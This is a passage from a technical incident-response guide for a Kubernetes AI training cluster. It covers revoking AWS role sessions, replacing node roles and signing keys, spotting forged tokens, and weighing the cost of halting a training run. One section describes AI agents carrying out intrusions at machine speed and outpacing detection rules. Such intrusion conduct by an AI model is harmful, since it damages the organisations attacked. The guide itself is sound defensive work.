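Before revoking sessions, the administrator should change the role's trust policy to accept only a new service account with a different name. Otherwise, an intruder with a valid federation token can immediately replace a revoked session.

According to AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials*, temporary credentials can't be revoked before they expire, but AWS evaluates their permissions at each request. An administrator can therefore make them useless by adding a policy that denies all actions. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a button that adds such a policy to a role. The policy applies to sessions that start before a cut-off about 30 seconds after the button is clicked, and doesn't affect later ones.

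The policy also denies access to the job's legitimate workers. Their software may keep using the denied credentials until they are due to expire, so the next checkpoint could fail. AWS also describes ways to deny a single session. With Pod Identity, the administrator could deny only the sessions that carry the compromised pod's UID, if session tags are enabled.

On Google Cloud and Azure, the administrator can remove the identity's permission on the bucket. They should measure how long the change takes to take effect by repeating a read with credentials issued before the change.

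#### Replace the node role

The administrator needs to replace the node's cloud role if the pod could reach the metadata service or the intruder had root. The role has no password to change, so the administrator should create a new role, start new nodes with it and move the workloads to those nodes. They can then deny all sessions of the old role. Denying them earlier would disrupt every node that still uses it.

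On EKS, a policy that denies everything doesn't stop the old credentials from logging in to the cluster, because EKS identifies callers through an AWS request that works even for an identity with no permissions. The administrator also has to remove the old role from the list of roles the cluster accepts.

If the intruder had root on the node, the administrator also needs to replace every pod on it, including the storage driver's. The administrator should then search the logs for anything the intruder created using the pods' identities.

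### Replace the signing keys

A stolen token works for only one service account, while someone with the signing key can create a token for any account and choose its audience and expiry. The API server accepts the token only if it includes the account's UID, but UIDs aren't secret, and cloud providers generally check only the account's name. Deleting a pod or an account doesn't help, because the intruder can sign a new token for its replacement.

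Forged tokens are harder to trace than legitimate ones because the API server didn't issue them. But a token identifier that appears in the request log without a record of being issued suggests a forgery. A gap in the issuance records would look the same, so the administrator should check for one first.

Replacing the key is necessary only if the intruder could have read it. On a self-managed cluster, anyone who had root on a control plane machine could have done so. On a managed service, the administrator usually has to ask the provider.

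In a planned replacement of the signing key, the administrator adds the new public key to every API server, starts signing with the new private key, and removes the old public key once the pods have new tokens. The longest wait is for 24-hour federation tokens, which kubelets renew after about 19 hours. Anyone who has stolen the old private key can keep using it during that wait.

In an emergency, the administrator should remove the old public key at once. Every existing service account token then fails, including those used by job controllers and storage drivers, and pods that need these tokens have to restart. Tokens stored in secrets don't renew themselves, so someone has to create new ones. The cloud provider may have kept a copy of the old public key. The administrator can test this with an old token and, if the provider still accepts it, suspend the trust policies until the provider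 rejects the token.

Kubernetes can also use an external signer, a feature that became stable in v1.36. The private key can then stay in a hardware security module or a cloud key service, where an intruder may be able to request signatures but can't copy the key.

### When the attacker works at machine speed

The 7,677 actions counted at Hugging Face on 11 July average one every 11 seconds. At that rate, an intruder would take about 160 actions in the 30 minutes that OpenAI's new rule gives its staff to assess an alert. Many of the agents' actions were useless. Elastic describes agents repeating steps that had already succeeded and issuing malformed commands straight after skilled ones. These patterns can help responders recognise an AI agent, but Elastic advises against blocking activity based on them alone.

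Detection can also be too slow even when it works as designed. Elastic's rule for federated sessions runs every 30 minutes, while the download in the example takes 27. On AKS, the audit log alone may add a delay of 15 minutes. Faster rules help, but slowing the download helps more. The limit of 100 megabits per second described earlier would give responders 44 hours, provided that the bucket refuses requests from outside the company's network.

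Some responses, such as removing a training account's RBAC bindings or denying a single pod's cloud session, are safe to automate because they affect little and are easy to reverse. Software shouldn't delete infrastructure service accounts or replace signing keys without human approval, because a false alarm could stop the whole cluster and an intruder could trigger one deliberately.

### The cost of stopping a training run

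Isolating a single pod usually stops the whole run, because the workers depend on each other. If a run uses 8,000 GPUs at $3 an hour each, and restarting it loses an hour to repeated work and waiting, the interruption costs $24,000. Stopping for two days to rebuild the cluster would cost about $1.15 million.

The first figure is small compared with the value of the weights. If their theft would cost the developer $100 million, stopping the run is worthwhile whenever it has more than a 0.024% chance of preventing the theft. Hardware faults also stop large runs regularly, so responders can use a restart procedure that already works. Frequent false alarms would change the calculation, since one a day for 90 days would cost $2.16 million.

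Once the run has stopped, the more disruptive steps add little further disruption. The administrator can recreate the service account, deny every session of the role and restart the job on other nodes under a new identity. If the intruder could write to the bucket, the run should resume from a checkpoint saved before the intrusion. Restarting may let the intruder back in if nobody knows how they got in, so keeping the run stopped for longer is safer in that case.

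The person on call at night needs the authority to stop the training run without first finding an executive. The developer should agree on this before the run begins and practise the procedure during a planned restart. The practice should measure the time from the first signal until the old credentials stop working.
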